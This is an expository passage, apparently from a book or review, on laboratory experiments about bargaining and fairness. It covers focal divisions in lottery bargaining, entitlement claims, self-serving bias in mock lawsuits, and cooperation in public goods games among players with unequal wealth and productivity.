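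The $5 player's knowledge mattered most because only the $5 player gains from a 20:80 split, and a $5 player who doesn't know that the other prize is larger has no grounds for asking for one. Informed $20 players also knew both prizes but, as Nalebuff would expect, had good reason not to mention them. The cluster at 50:50 also suggests that few informed $20 players minded having the higher expected winnings, since those who did could have offered the other player more than 50 tickets without being asked.

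Envy could still explain part of the shift. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, applied to expected money, a 50:50 split is worth 2.50 − 7.50a to a $5 player who knows both prizes. If a is 0.467, the average estimate from other experiments, this value is negative, and the player would refuse anything below about 56 tickets. With the average b of 0.331, the same player would not want more than 80. The formula therefore allows any division that gives the $5 player between 56 and 80 tickets, but it doesn't explain why agreements clustered at 50 and 80.

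Disagreement was most common, at 33%, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and neither could be sure what the other knew. A $20 player who hears that the other prize is only $5 may honestly doubt it, and the $5 player cannot tell honest doubt from a bargaining ploy. Disagreement fell to 19% when it was common knowledge which player knew both prizes. But pairs with an uninformed $5 player disagreed slightly more often with common knowledge than without it.

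Without common knowledge, informed $5 players got better terms when they agreed, but they agreed less often, and Roth found that the two effects cancelled out. For example, a player who gets 50 tickets in 92% of games averages 46 tickets per game, and one who agrees in only 67% of games needs about 69 tickets per agreement to match that. Roth concluded that players behaved as if they had correctly judged the trade-off between asking for more and risking disagreement, rather than simply holding out for unrealistic shares.

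### Two focal divisions and the risk of deadlock

In *Toward a focal-point theory of bargaining* (1985), Roth suggested that bargainers look for opening positions that are credible for some special reason, and that these positions become focal points. He proposed a simple model in which two players coordinate between two such points, and the frequency of disagreement depends on where the points lie.

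Roth and Schoumaker analyse a two-stage game that shows how this can happen. Each player first states a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each player then either repeats their own demand or accepts the other's offer, without knowing what the other will do. Suppose the $20 player has demanded 50 tickets and the $5 player 80. The table shows how many tickets each player then receives, with the $20 player's number first.

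| | $5 player repeats | $5 player accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **$20 player repeats** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| **$20 player accepts** | 20, 80 | 20, 50 |

The $20 player can accept and get 20 tickets for certain, or repeat and get 50 if the other player gives way. Repeating is worthwhile if the probability that the $5 player also repeats is below 60%. The $5 player compares a certain 50 tickets with a possible 80, so the limit for that player is 37.5%. In Harsanyi's classical treatment, rational players expect the one with the lower limit to concede. Here that is the $5 player, so the tickets are split 50:50, as in Nash's solution.

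But the payoffs don't force the players to hold these expectations. If both expect the $20 player to concede, 20:80 is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, neither knows who will concede. The $5 player repeats with probability 0.6 and the $20 player with probability 0.375, so they end in deadlock 22.5% of the time. Deadlock in this equilibrium becomes more likely as the two focal divisions move apart. The rate would be about 17% if equal money required 25:75, and about 36% if it required 10:90.

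Pairs in which both players knew the prizes failed to agree in 17% or 26% of games, so the calculated 22.5% is a reasonable approximation. But the calculation implies that players with only one focal division should always agree, and 14% and 8% of games ended without agreement when neither player knew both prizes. It also assumes that both players recognise both divisions, so it cannot explain why disagreement was most common when only the $5 player knew both prizes.

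### Training players to expect a division

If expectations select the outcome, changing what players expect should change it. Roth and Schoumaker tested this with 30 students and prizes of $40 and $10, for which equal expected money again requires 20:80. Each student played the two-stage game 25 times. In two of the three groups, the first 15 opponents were computer programs, although the students believed they were people. In one of these groups, the programs playing as $10 players insisted on about 80 tickets, and those playing as $40 players accepted such demands. In the other, the programs steered play towards 50:50 in the same way. Students in the third group, the control, played one another throughout.

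In the last ten games, players faced other members of their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15. They had not known beforehand that anyone would see these records.

| Group | $40 player's average share in agreements | Games without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained towards 20:80 | 27.3% | 9 of 50 |
| Control | 43.2% | 15 of 50 |
| Trained towards 50:50 | 49.7% | 9 of 50 |

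The differences persisted over all ten games, with no significant drift. Players who expected opponents to insist on equal money kept meeting opponents who did. The trained groups also reached agreement more often than the control group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Training towards 50:50 worked better than training towards 20:80. Every agreement in the 50:50 group gave the $40 player between 45 and 53 tickets, while agreements in the 20:80 group gave that player between 11 and 50. Roth and Schoumaker suggest that the students had arrived with expectations closer to 50:50, as the control group's results indicate. Each opponent's record was also on the screen, which constantly reminded players of the precedent, and ten games among the same ten people may be too few for a precedent to lose its effect.

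In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) gave precedents a harder test by training players on one of four divisions, some of which they had a small incentive to abandon. Groups of 12 students played the Nash demand game for tickets towards a $10 prize, with up to 10 tickets available to player I and up to 5 to player II. Students took each role about half the time and changed partners after every game. The limit on claims was slightly blurred, as in Nash's own model, so the computer accepted claims just beyond it with a probability that fell as the claims grew.

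Students played ten practice games against computer programs whose claims gradually approached one of the solutions, then 40 games with one another. Their screens showed the latest claims of all their possible opponents and, in most sessions, the average amount any claim would earn against those claims. Distance in the table is measured in tickets, along a straight line from the solution to the average of the groups' median claims.

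| Solution used in training | Tickets for players I and II | Distance at the start of real play | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 and 4.1 | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 and 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Nash | 8.4 and 2.9 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 and 2.1 | 0.98 | 1.55 |

Training brought students fairly close to each solution, but they then abandoned the egalitarian and utilitarian ones. The five groups that started with both players claiming about 4.1 ended with median claims averaging about 6.7 for player I and 3.5 for player II, close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Because claims moved in steps of a tenth of a ticket, the blurred game had 12 exact equilibria, running from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5). Of the four solutions, only Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky lie within that range.

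The shape of the problem helps explain the drift from equality. Moving from the egalitarian to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives player I 2.7 more tickets and takes only 0.7 from player II. Player I can therefore claim a little more with only a small extra risk of rejection, and player II can remove that risk by giving up little. The incentives were tiny. Given the median claims in the main sessions, one side could have gained between 0.2 and 0.7 of a ticket at the start of real play, worth at most about seven cents, and almost nothing by the end.

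Afterwards, the students marked on the screen what they thought was a fair share for each player. Their answers differed greatly from group to group, and a group's median answer closely followed the median claim it had ended with. A group's "fair" amount was one ticket higher for each extra ticket that player I had been claiming. The link was much weaker for individuals, whose last claims accounted for only 14% of the variation in their answers. About 35% of the 252 students said that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, and the rest thought it acceptable to use one's bargaining power.

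Binmore and colleagues conclude that small strategic advantages determine which conventions last, and that people come to regard the surviving convention as fair. They accept that norms guide behaviour, but argue that a norm that isn't an equilibrium will not last, so fairness cannot explain bargaining independently of incentives.

### The case for putting fairness first

Researchers who explain bargaining mainly by fairness norms can accept much of this evidence. Bicchieri argues that norms rest on beliefs about what other people do and expect, and ten games against programmed opponents could easily create such beliefs. The students might then have been sincerely reporting their group's norm when they said what was fair. Norms would still guide behaviour on this explanation, but half an hour in a laboratory could change what they require.

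Another objection is that the roles changed, so everyone was player I about half the time and even a lopsided convention treated people equally over the session. A student could expect 4.1 tickets per game under the egalitarian solution and an average of 5.65 over both roles under Nash's solution, so fair-minded people might well have left the egalitarian solution to make everyone better off. But by the same reasoning, the groups trained on the utilitarian solution should have kept it, since it gave everyone an average of 6 tickets, and they moved away from it. Fairness over the whole session therefore explains only the move away from the egalitarian solution, while incentives explain both moves.

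Binmore and his co-authors acknowledge that showing students how much each claim would earn may have made the highest-earning claim the conspicuous choice. When they removed this information, students still drifted away from the egalitarian solution in much the same way. But they ran this check only for the egalitarian solution, and the screen still showed everyone's latest claims.

The lottery games with chips provide better evidence for the priority of norms. Players given comparable information about chips or about money had the same arguments and strategies available, but only the information about money led them away from equal chances. The game's incentives cannot account for this, so players must have arrived with the idea that money matters for fairness and chips don't. Binmore could reply that they had learned this idea in everyday dealings, where it was part of an equilibrium. Roth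 and Schoumaker also trace such shared expectations largely to earlier experience, but neither experiment followed people long enough to show how people acquire them.

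## Dividing a sum that the bargainers earned unequally

Players in the lottery games had done nothing to deserve the larger prize. But business partners usually divide something they have produced together, and the partner who put in more may feel entitled to more. Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) compare three rules for such cases in *When Norms are Abandoned*. Suppose two people put v₁ and v₂ into a joint project that returns a total of M.

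- Equal division gives each person half of the total, M/2.
- Equal gain gives each person their own input back plus half of the profit, so the first person gets v₁ + (M − v₁ − v₂)/2.
- Proportional division gives each person the same share of the total as their share of the inputs, so the first person gets M × v₁/(v₁ + v₂).

If the inputs are 30 and 10 and the project returns 80, the profit is 40.

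| Rule | What the larger contributor gets | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 80/2 | 40:40 |
| Equal gain | 30 + 40/2 | 50:30 |
| Proportional division | 80 × 30/40 | 60:20 |

Each rule treats the two people equally in some respect. Under equal division they take home the same amount, under equal gain they make the same profit, and under proportional division they earn the same return on each dollar they put in. How much the rules differ depends on how profitable the project is. If the same inputs returned 400, equal gain would give 210:190, which is close to an equal split, while proportional division would give 300:100. If they returned only 40, the two people would get back their 30 and 10 under both of these rules.

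Most of the welfare functions introduced earlier depend on what happens if the talks fail. If each person then gets their input back, the Nash product, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the egalitarian function all select 50:30. If both lose everything, all three select 40:40. The utilitarian function ranks all divisions equally, because each adds up to 80. None of these functions singles out 60:20, so someone who asks for 60 has to argue that contributions matter in themselves, even when they give the contributor no extra bargaining power.

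### Claims that the budget can no longer cover

In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) tested whether this argument works. First-year students in Vienna bargained in 45 anonymous pairs. Each pair played the heads of two departments in a firm with a salary budget of 2,490 points. The firm had always paid more to the better performer, and a 16-question general knowledge quiz decided who that was. The winner earned a claim to 1,660 points and the loser a claim to 830. Both learned who had done better, but not the scores.

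The two then rolled dice. With a probability of 1/12, the firm would pay the claims in full. Otherwise its budget fell to 2,050 points, 440 less than the total claims, and the two had 15 minutes to agree on a division by exchanging proposals and messages. If they failed, both got only their fee for attending. The quiz winner therefore had no more bargaining power than the loser, and Nash's solution is 1,025 points each. Gächter and Riedl note that in similar earlier experiments without claims, almost every pair had split the money equally.

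Just before bargaining, each player privately stated what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division. The most common answer was two-thirds for the winner, in proportion to the claims, and very few players named an equal split. The table gives average shares for the quiz winner.

| | Stated by winners | Stated by losers |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share, all players | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Fair share, players who made an opening offer | 66.7% | 61.1% |
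| Share in the opening offer | 71.6% | 52.4% |

Losers largely agreed with winners about what was fair. On average they thought they should get less than 40%, and the difference between the two groups was only weakly significant (p = 0.078). In their opening proposals, winners asked for about 5 percentage points more than they had called fair, and losers offered winners about 9 points less. Losers who opened close to an equal split were mostly bargaining, since they did not believe that an equal split was fair.

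The final agreements gave the winner 60.5% on average. The most common agreement gave the winner two-thirds, and only 11% were equal splits. The winner tended to get more when either player had thought a larger share for the winner was fair. Gächter and Riedl conclude that a claim can act as a "moral property right", which one side feels entitled to defend and the other feels obliged to respect, even though no rule of the game enforces it.

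Differences of opinion about fair shares mainly caused delay. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares that the two players considered fair for themselves added up to more than the whole budget. When such pairs agreed, they took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for pairs with compatible views. Players whose views were further apart made smaller concessions and made them later. Many pairs settled in the last minute, as in other experiments with a deadline. In those pairs, the share that the winner considered fair for the winner was on average 5.2 percentage points higher than the share the loser considered fair for the winner, compared with 0.3 points in pairs that settled earlier. Gächter and Riedl found only an indirect link between differences of opinion and impasses.

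One objection is that quiz winners are cleverer and therefore bargain better. Gächter and Riedl reply that clever people would then also get more in games without claims, where nearly everyone gets half. It is harder to tell which feature of the claims led losers to accept less than half. An equal split would have paid them 1,025 points, nearly 200 more than they had been due before the budget was cut, and a raise for one person is hard to justify when the firm is short of money. The average agreement gave the winner about 1,240 points and the loser 810, so losers gave up only about 20 points of their original claim and winners about 420. Some pairs may have protected the smaller salary and cut only the larger one, but that cannot explain the most common agreement, which reduced the loser's pay to about 683 points.

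The instructions also mentioned only one way of dividing a budget, two to one, and described it as the firm's long-standing policy. The proportional split therefore rewarded knowledge, but it also followed precedent and was a conspicuous ratio. All the pairs had earned their claims, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect would have remained if a coin toss had decided who got the larger claim.

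### When luck decides who contributes more

The card game that Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran in 1992 gives some idea of how people treat contributions they have not earned. A player dealt three of the four aces supplied three-quarters of what the pair needed, but only by luck. Isoni and colleagues report that about half of the players with uneven hands still demanded £5 of the £10, compared with 95% of those with two aces. Few players with three aces demanded the proportional share of £7.50, whereas the proportional split was the most common agreement in Vienna.

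The uneven deal influenced only some players. Of those with three aces, 36% demanded either £6 or £7.50, which is too much if the other player demands £5. At these rates, two randomly paired players would make incompatible demands in at least 17% of uneven deals, compared with at most 10% of even ones. The arbitrary difference in contributions seems to have made agreement harder, because it gave players a second possible division that most of them did not use.

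The contrast is only suggestive because the two experiments differ in other ways. The card players could not communicate, and the aces were divided three to one instead of two to one. Pham and colleagues cite closer comparisons from experiments in which the bargainers have different disagreement payoffs. Equal splits are common when the experimenter assigns these payoffs at random, but other divisions become more common than the equal split when players earn the payoffs in a task. Proposers in the ultimatum game also made fewer equal offers when they had earned their role.

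Bargainers do not always accept a claim based on the other side's past success. Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues studied pairs in which one person had gained an advantage over the other. They expected losers to think the past called for compensation and winners to think it was irrelevant. Such pairs did settle less often than pairs with an equal history. When the winner had gained at a third person's expense, the two agreed more closely on what was fair. In Vienna, the quiz winner's larger claim also came at the loser's expense, yet losers largely accepted it. Gächter and Riedl cite earlier research suggesting that people regard success in a knowledge quiz as deserved, which may explain the difference.

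### Choosing a rule before knowing whom it will favour

People may also disagree because they hold different principles, regardless of whether they contributed more or less. To measure this, Pham and colleagues asked 114 students at a Japanese university to choose one of the three rules before they knew whether they would be larger or smaller contributors. The students then did a tedious task, moving sliders on a screen. In each pair, the better performer received 400 to 600 yen and the other received 100 to 300. Both had to invest all of it in a joint project that returned 1,000 to 2,000 yen. If they couldn't agree on how to divide the return, each got back only what they had invested. They played eight rounds with changing partners.

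When two players had chosen the same rule, they saw what it would pay them and each decided whether to accept. If both accepted, they got that division without bargaining. If either refused, or if the players had chosen different rules, they had to bargain.

| Rule | Students who chose it | Refused when their partner had chosen it too | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 25% | 15% | only larger contributors |
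| Equal gain | 40% | 26% | 23 larger and 21 smaller contributors |
| Proportional division | 35% | 33% | almost only smaller contributors |

No rule had a majority. Men chose proportional division more often than women (43% against 24%), though the overall difference between men's and women's choices was only weakly significant. Since nobody yet knew who would benefit, the choices are reasonable evidence that people sincerely hold different ideas of fairness. Pham and colleagues had expected proportional division to be by far the most popular rule, because it had been in earlier experiments where the total grew in proportion to the inputs.

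Of the pairs that shared a rule, 48% still ended up bargaining. Players accepted the shared rule in 74% of cases, but a single refusal was enough to start bargaining. Most refusals came from players who did badly under the rule. Players who had chosen proportional division and then received only 100 yen refused it about 90% of the time, while those who received 500 or 600 yen never did. The pattern reversed under equal division, which two-thirds of players with 600 yen refused. Some of them had an especially good reason to refuse, because when the project returned less than 1,200 yen, half of it was less than their own money back.

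This design doesn't cleanly test whether people with the same principles find it easier to bargain, because pairs who kept their shared rule never had to bargain. The Vienna experiment comes closer, since everyone bargained, and pairs whose judgments were compatible agreed considerably faster. But those players made their judgments about a particular sum after they knew their roles. Two people who endorse the same general rule can still disagree once one of them sees that following it means getting 20 instead of 40.

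Players also refused more often when bargaining was less risky. They refused the shared rule 35% of the time in free bargaining with messages and proposals, where pairs earned an average of 95% of the available money. In the Nash demand game without messages, they refused it 20% of the time, and pairs earned 77%. People who know that talks usually succeed can reopen an acceptable agreement with little risk.

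When pairs bargained freely, 52% of their agreements were closer to equal gain than to either other rule. Among pairs who had abandoned proportional division in free bargaining, the figure was 64%. Pham and colleagues suggest that equal gain serves as a compromise, which fits the evidence from contracts that people often settle on a middle option. But players in this game got their inputs back if they failed to agree, so equal gain is also Nash's solution, and players who cared nothing for fairness might have agreed on it too. Bargaining power cannot explain why 40% chose equal gain at the start, before they knew their inputs or how they would negotiate.

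Ties in the slider task give a further hint that people care how a contribution came about. The computer broke ties at random, so one of two equally good performers received the larger endowment by luck. Tied players were more likely than others to refuse equal gain, and some wrote in their messages that equal scores were a reason to ignore the equal-gain division. They presumably objected to counting something neither player had earned as a contribution. The study is a preprint and this result comes from a small part of its sample, but it agrees with the result of the card game.

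### Judging fairness from one's own side

Once people know their position, self-interest can influence which rule they consider fair, as well as whether they stick to it. In a 1979 study by Messick and Sentis, participants read that someone who had worked 7 hours had received $25, and had to say what someone who had worked 10 hours should get. Equal pay would be $25 and proportional pay $35.71. Participants who imagined working the 10 hours themselves answered $35.24 on average, almost exactly the proportional amount. Those who imagined that the other person had worked the 10 hours answered $30.29, about halfway between equal and proportional pay. The hours and the pay were the same in both versions, so people evidently gave more weight to the proportional rule when it favoured them.

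This is a self-serving bias, a tendency to reach judgments that suit oneself. People may also misjudge how much each person contributed. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites a study in which spouses each overestimated their own share of tasks such as cleaning the house and making breakfast. If each partner sincerely believes they did 60% of the work, the two will disagree about the proportional division even though they agree on the rule.

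Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found a self-serving bias in judgments of fairness in negotiations where failing to settle led to a costly strike. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with a mock lawsuit, in which a plaintiff sues a defendant for $100,000 over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Although both sides read the same file, plaintiffs' predictions of what a judge would award were on average almost twice as large as defendants'.

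Such a gap could mean only that pessimistic people settle easily and optimistic people don't. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, therefore varied whether participants learned their side before or after reading the file. Participants who didn't yet know their side had no motive to favour either party's evidence. Impasses were more frequent when participants knew their side as they read, which suggests that the bias arises while people interpret the evidence. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and found largely similar results.

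In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) then looked for a way to reduce the bias. They paired 98 business students and gave them 27 pages of evidence and half an hour to settle. Every five minutes both sides made sealed offers, and each round without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never settled, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560, an amount nobody knew beforehand. The students' results counted towards their grades. After reading the file, each student in half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

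| | Control group | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The difference is large, but with only 49 pairs its exact size is uncertain. Listing weaknesses also seems to have made the remaining disagreements less harmful. In the control group, pairs took longer to settle when the plaintiff expected much more than the defendant, but this was not true of pairs who had listed their weaknesses. Telling people about the bias had not worked in an earlier experiment. Participants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

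The lawsuit experiment is weaker evidence about fairness than about predictions. A plaintiff who expects a generous judge has a selfish reason to hold out, because the expected award determines what disagreement is worth. Settling in the first round would have saved a pair $60,000 in fees compared with never settling. That is far more than the average gap in the control group, so at first most pairs had plenty of room to agree. By the last round, settling would save them only $10,000, and a gap of $21,783 could prevent agreement even between two people who didn't care about fairness. In Vienna, the bargainers knew they would get nothing if they failed to agree, so the delays there are better evidence that differing ideas of fairness slow bargaining.

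Professional negotiators may not be much less biased than students. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found a similar bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The negotiators were not randomly assigned to sides, so the study cannot establish the cause as the mock lawsuit can. But Babcock and colleagues give a plausible reason to doubt that experience removes the bias. A lawyer who receives a disappointing judgment can blame the judge, and would need many such disappointments before suspecting that his or her own predictions were wrong.

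## Public goods with unequal wealth and productivity

In a public goods game, the experimenter divides the pot equally. Unlike business partners dividing what they have produced, group members with unequal means can therefore disagree only about how much each should contribute. They could all contribute the same amount of money or the same share of what they have, and people can defend either rule as fair.

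Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, extended the standard game to players who differ in two ways. Player i has an endowment eᵢ and a productivity rᵢ, the factor by which the experimenter multiplies that player's contributions. Productivities lie between 1 and the number of players n, so the game is still a social dilemma. A player who contributes a fraction xᵢ of the endowment ends the round with

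uᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)eᵢ + (r₁e₁x₁ + r₂e₂x₂ + … + rₙeₙxₙ)/n.

Suppose two players have 100 units between them, and their productivities are 1.9 and 1.3. Each unit player 1 contributes gives each player 0.95, so player 1 loses 0.05 by contributing it. Each unit player 2 contributes gives each player 0.65, so player 2 loses 0.35. If both contribute everything, they end up with equal amounts, whatever they started with, because the returns are split equally.

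If both players start with 50 units and contribute everything, each gets (95 + 65)/2, or 80. If player 1 starts with 75 and player 2 with 25, full contribution pays each of them 87.5, because the more productive player contributes more of the money. If player 2 has the 75 instead, each gets only 72.5. Player 2 would then prefer that nobody contributed, and player 1 can't change this with a threat, since the worst player 1 can do is stop contributing.

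### When reciprocity can sustain full contributions

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat that one lapse will end cooperation for good can sustain full contributions if the probability δ of another round is high enough. Let A be what player i receives in a round from the others' full contributions, and B the net cost of player i's own:

A = (sum of rⱼeⱼ over the other players)/n, and B = (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ.

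A player who holds back saves B now and loses A − B in every later round, so holding back doesn't pay if B ≤ (A − B) × δ/(1 − δ). This simplifies to

B ≤ δA.

Hauser and colleagues prove that if this condition fails for any player with money, no other strategies can sustain full contribution either.

With 50 units each, player 2's B is 17.5 and A is 47.5, so δ must be at least 0.37 for player 2 to keep contributing, but only 0.08 for player 1. Giving player 2, who is less productive, a smaller endowment makes full contribution easier to sustain, because player 2 has less to hold back and player 1 has more to withdraw in response. If player 1 has 75 units and player 2 has 25, a δ of 0.23 is enough for both. So if δ is 0.3, full contribution is possible with these unequal endowments but not with equal ones.

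Too much inequality also prevents cooperation. If player 1 has 95 of the 100 units, full contribution gives player 1 93.5, so player 1 would rather keep the 95. When the players are equally productive, unequal endowments don't help, because full contribution is possible with equal endowments whenever it is possible at all.

### Five kinds of pair

To test these ideas, Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each player knew the other's endowment and productivity, which stayed fixed. Pairs played at least 20 rounds, and after the 20th, each further round had a one-half chance of taking place. Participants received $1 plus a bonus that averaged $1.70.

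The table gives average results over the first 20 rounds for the 203 pairs that finished. The surplus is the amount by which a pair's earnings exceeded its endowments. Player 1 comes first in each pair of numbers.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Share of tokens contributed | Surplus | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3% | 71.6, 71.7 |
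| Unequal wealth only | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4% | 78.8, 50.6 |
| Unequal productivity only | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8% | 71.6, 72.2 |
| Aligned | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 73.5% | 55.1% | 84.2, 70.8 |
| Misaligned | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 45.5% | 23.1% | 43.5, 79.5 |

Unequal wealth reduced contributions by about a third when the players were equally productive. It did not reduce them when the richer player was also the more productive one, and these pairs earned the most. Starting with 25 tokens instead of 50 lowered the less productive player's earnings only slightly, from 72.2 to 70.8 a round, while the more productive player earned nearly 13 more.

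In theory, aligned inequality should make cooperation more stable and each token more productive. The experiment mainly supports the second effect. Aligned pairs contributed 73.5% of their tokens, almost the same as the 72.8% contributed by pairs with equal endowments, so nearly all of their extra surplus came from the more productive player holding more tokens. If aligned pairs had contributed 72.8%, their surplus would still have been about 54.6%.

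Contributions in misaligned pairs were already low near the start and did not fall significantly between the first five rounds and the last five, although the published summary also describes cooperation in these pairs as quickly breaking down. Contributions declined significantly only in the pairs with unequal wealth and equal productivity, from 54.0% to 43.9%.

The poor results of those pairs need further explanation, because full contribution is theoretically possible for them if δ is at least 0.75. But that calculation assumes that players respond to any defection by never cooperating again, so a single mistake would end cooperation. In computer simulations in which players sometimes made mistakes, Hauser and colleagues found that successful groups mostly used a more forgiving strategy, win-stay, lose-shift. A player using it contributes everything if all players contributed the same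 fraction in the previous round, and nothing otherwise. After a lapse, everyone contributes nothing for one round and then resumes full contribution.

One round of punishment is too weak to deter a rich player who is no more productive than the poor one from holding back. That player saves 15 tokens by holding back and loses only 5 from the missed round of cooperation (80 minus 75). In an aligned pair, the rich player would save 3.75 tokens and lose 12.5. The simulations produced substantial cooperation in the same three treatments as the experiment, but this doesn't show that the participants followed this strategy.

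### Equal tokens or equal shares

When one player has 75 tokens and the other 25, two contribution rules are especially easy to state. Each could contribute 25 tokens, which is all the poorer player has, or each could contribute everything. The table lists the payoffs calculated from the formula under each rule, with the richer player's first.

| | Nobody contributes | 25 tokens each | Everything | Richer player's actual contribution |
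|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer player more productive | 75, 25 | 90, 40 | 87.5, 87.5 | 73.4% |
| Equally productive | 75, 25 | 90, 40 | 80, 80 | 47.2% |
| Richer player less productive | 75, 25 | 90, 40 | 72.5, 72.5 | 39.7% |

This is the same kind of bargaining problem as dividing the return from a joint project. When both players contribute the same number of tokens, each gains 15 over not cooperating, while contributing everything leaves them with equal final amounts. If contributing nothing is treated as the disagreement outcome, the egalitarian function selects equal tokens in all three rows. The richer player always does better under equal tokens than under full contribution, and the poorer player always does worse.

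In an aligned pair, moving from equal tokens to full contribution costs the richer player 2.5 tokens and brings the other player 47.5. The figures are 10 and 40 when the players are equally productive, and 17.5 and 32.5 in a misaligned pair. Richer players contributed less when they had to give up more for a smaller gain to the other player. Similarly, people bargaining over contracts were more willing to accept the smaller payoff when the other side gained a lot from it. Three treatments are too few to establish the pattern, and richer players in misaligned pairs had another reason to contribute less, because full contribution left them worse off than no contribution.

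Hauser and colleagues report that in aligned pairs, most richer players matched the share that the poorer player gave, even though this meant giving three times as many tokens. Misaligned pairs followed no clear norm. In 12.4% of their rounds, both players contributed exactly 25 tokens.

Whether the richer player in a misaligned pair was uncooperative depends on the rule used to judge contributions. Hauser and colleagues counted a choice as reciprocal if the player gave at least the share the other had given in the previous round. By this measure, the poorer player reciprocated in 85.9% of rounds and the richer one in only 44.9%. But the richer player contributed about 30 tokens a round on average, nearly twice as many as the poorer one, and gained only 4.5 tokens from cooperating, compared with 18.5 for the poorer one. A richer player who thought both should contribute the same number of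 tokens could reasonably have felt generous, even if the poorer player felt cheated.

### How unequal endowments should be

An organisation that can decide who controls its resources may want cooperation to survive bad conditions, or it may want the largest total. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) shows that these aims require different endowments. The most resilient distribution sustains full contribution at the lowest possible δ. The total-maximising distribution, which Hübner and colleagues call efficiency-maximising, produces the largest total among those that can sustain full contribution at a given δ.

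For two players, the resilient distribution follows from the condition B ≤ δA. Player 1 requires δ to be at least (2 − r₁)e₁/(r₂e₂), which rises as player 1 gets a larger endowment, and player 2 requires at least (2 − r₂)e₂/(r₁e₁), which falls. The higher of the two requirements is lowest when they are equal, which gives

e₁/e₂ = √[r₂(2 − r₂) / (r₁(2 − r₁))].

With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, this ratio is about 2.2, so player 1 should have 68.6 of the 100 units. The next table compares several endowments for the same two players.

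| Player 1's endowment | Payoff to each if both contribute everything | Lowest δ that sustains this |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72.5 | impossible |
| 50 | 80.0 | 0.37 |
| 68.6 | 85.6 | 0.17 |
| 75 | 87.5 | 0.23 |
| 86.7 | 91.0 | 0.50 |
| 95 | 93.5 | impossible |

If δ is 0.5, giving player 1 about 86.7 units maximises the total, but player 1 would then stop contributing if the future became even slightly less certain. Hübner and colleagues prove that the total-maximising distribution is always more unequal than the resilient one, except when the players are equally productive or δ is so low that only one distribution works.

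To see how the two aims might be balanced, they simulated players who occasionally compare their strategy with a random alternative and tend to switch if the alternative would have paid more. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, and mistakes in about 4% of decisions, the total was highest when the more productive player had 79% of the money, close to the 75% in the aligned treatment. When the simulated players made more mistakes or learned less reliably, the best distribution was generally closer to the resilient one.

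The case for inequality weakens in larger groups. In the most resilient distribution, the largest endowment can exceed the smallest by a factor of at most

(n − 1)/(n − r),

where r is the highest productivity. For a pair with a highest productivity of 1.9, the limit is 10. In a group of ten with the same highest productivity, it is 1.11, so nobody should have more than about 11% more than anyone else. A single member's contribution returns little to that member in a large group, however productive the member is, so everyone has nearly the same temptation to hold back. The 75:25 split that worked well for pairs is therefore a poor guide to a large organisation or a country.

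Neither aim accounts for what happens to people if cooperation fails. The resilient distribution gives everyone something, but the total-maximising one can leave the least productive members with nothing of their own, so that they depend entirely on the others' contributions. Even in the aligned treatment, the less productive player would have had 25 tokens instead of 50 if nobody had contributed. The participants knew productivity exactly, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount of inequality is hard to find when productivity is uncertain.

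### When only wealth is unequal

Most experiments on inequality give players different endowments but the same productivity. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, pooled individual data from 24 published experiments of this general type, covering about 58,900 choices by 7,650 people in groups of three to five. They excluded experiments with pairs, including the one by Hauser and colleagues, because two people can reciprocate directly in a way that members of larger groups cannot.

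On average, equal groups contributed 58.6% of their money and unequal groups 45.6%. Poor members, defined as those at or below their group's median endowment, gave 55.3% of what they had, which was not significantly different from the 58% given by members of equal groups. Rich members gave only 43.2%.

The difference between rich and poor also depended on how unequal the group was. Suchon and Théroude measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.25 if half of a group has three times as much as the other half. The table gives the shares that their statistical model predicts.

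| Gini coefficient | Poor contribute | Rich contribute | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 56.2% | 52.6% | 3.5 |
| 0.125 | 55.2% | 49.0% | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 53.1% | 41.0% | 12.1 |
| 0.45 | 50.5% | 30.7% | 19.8 |

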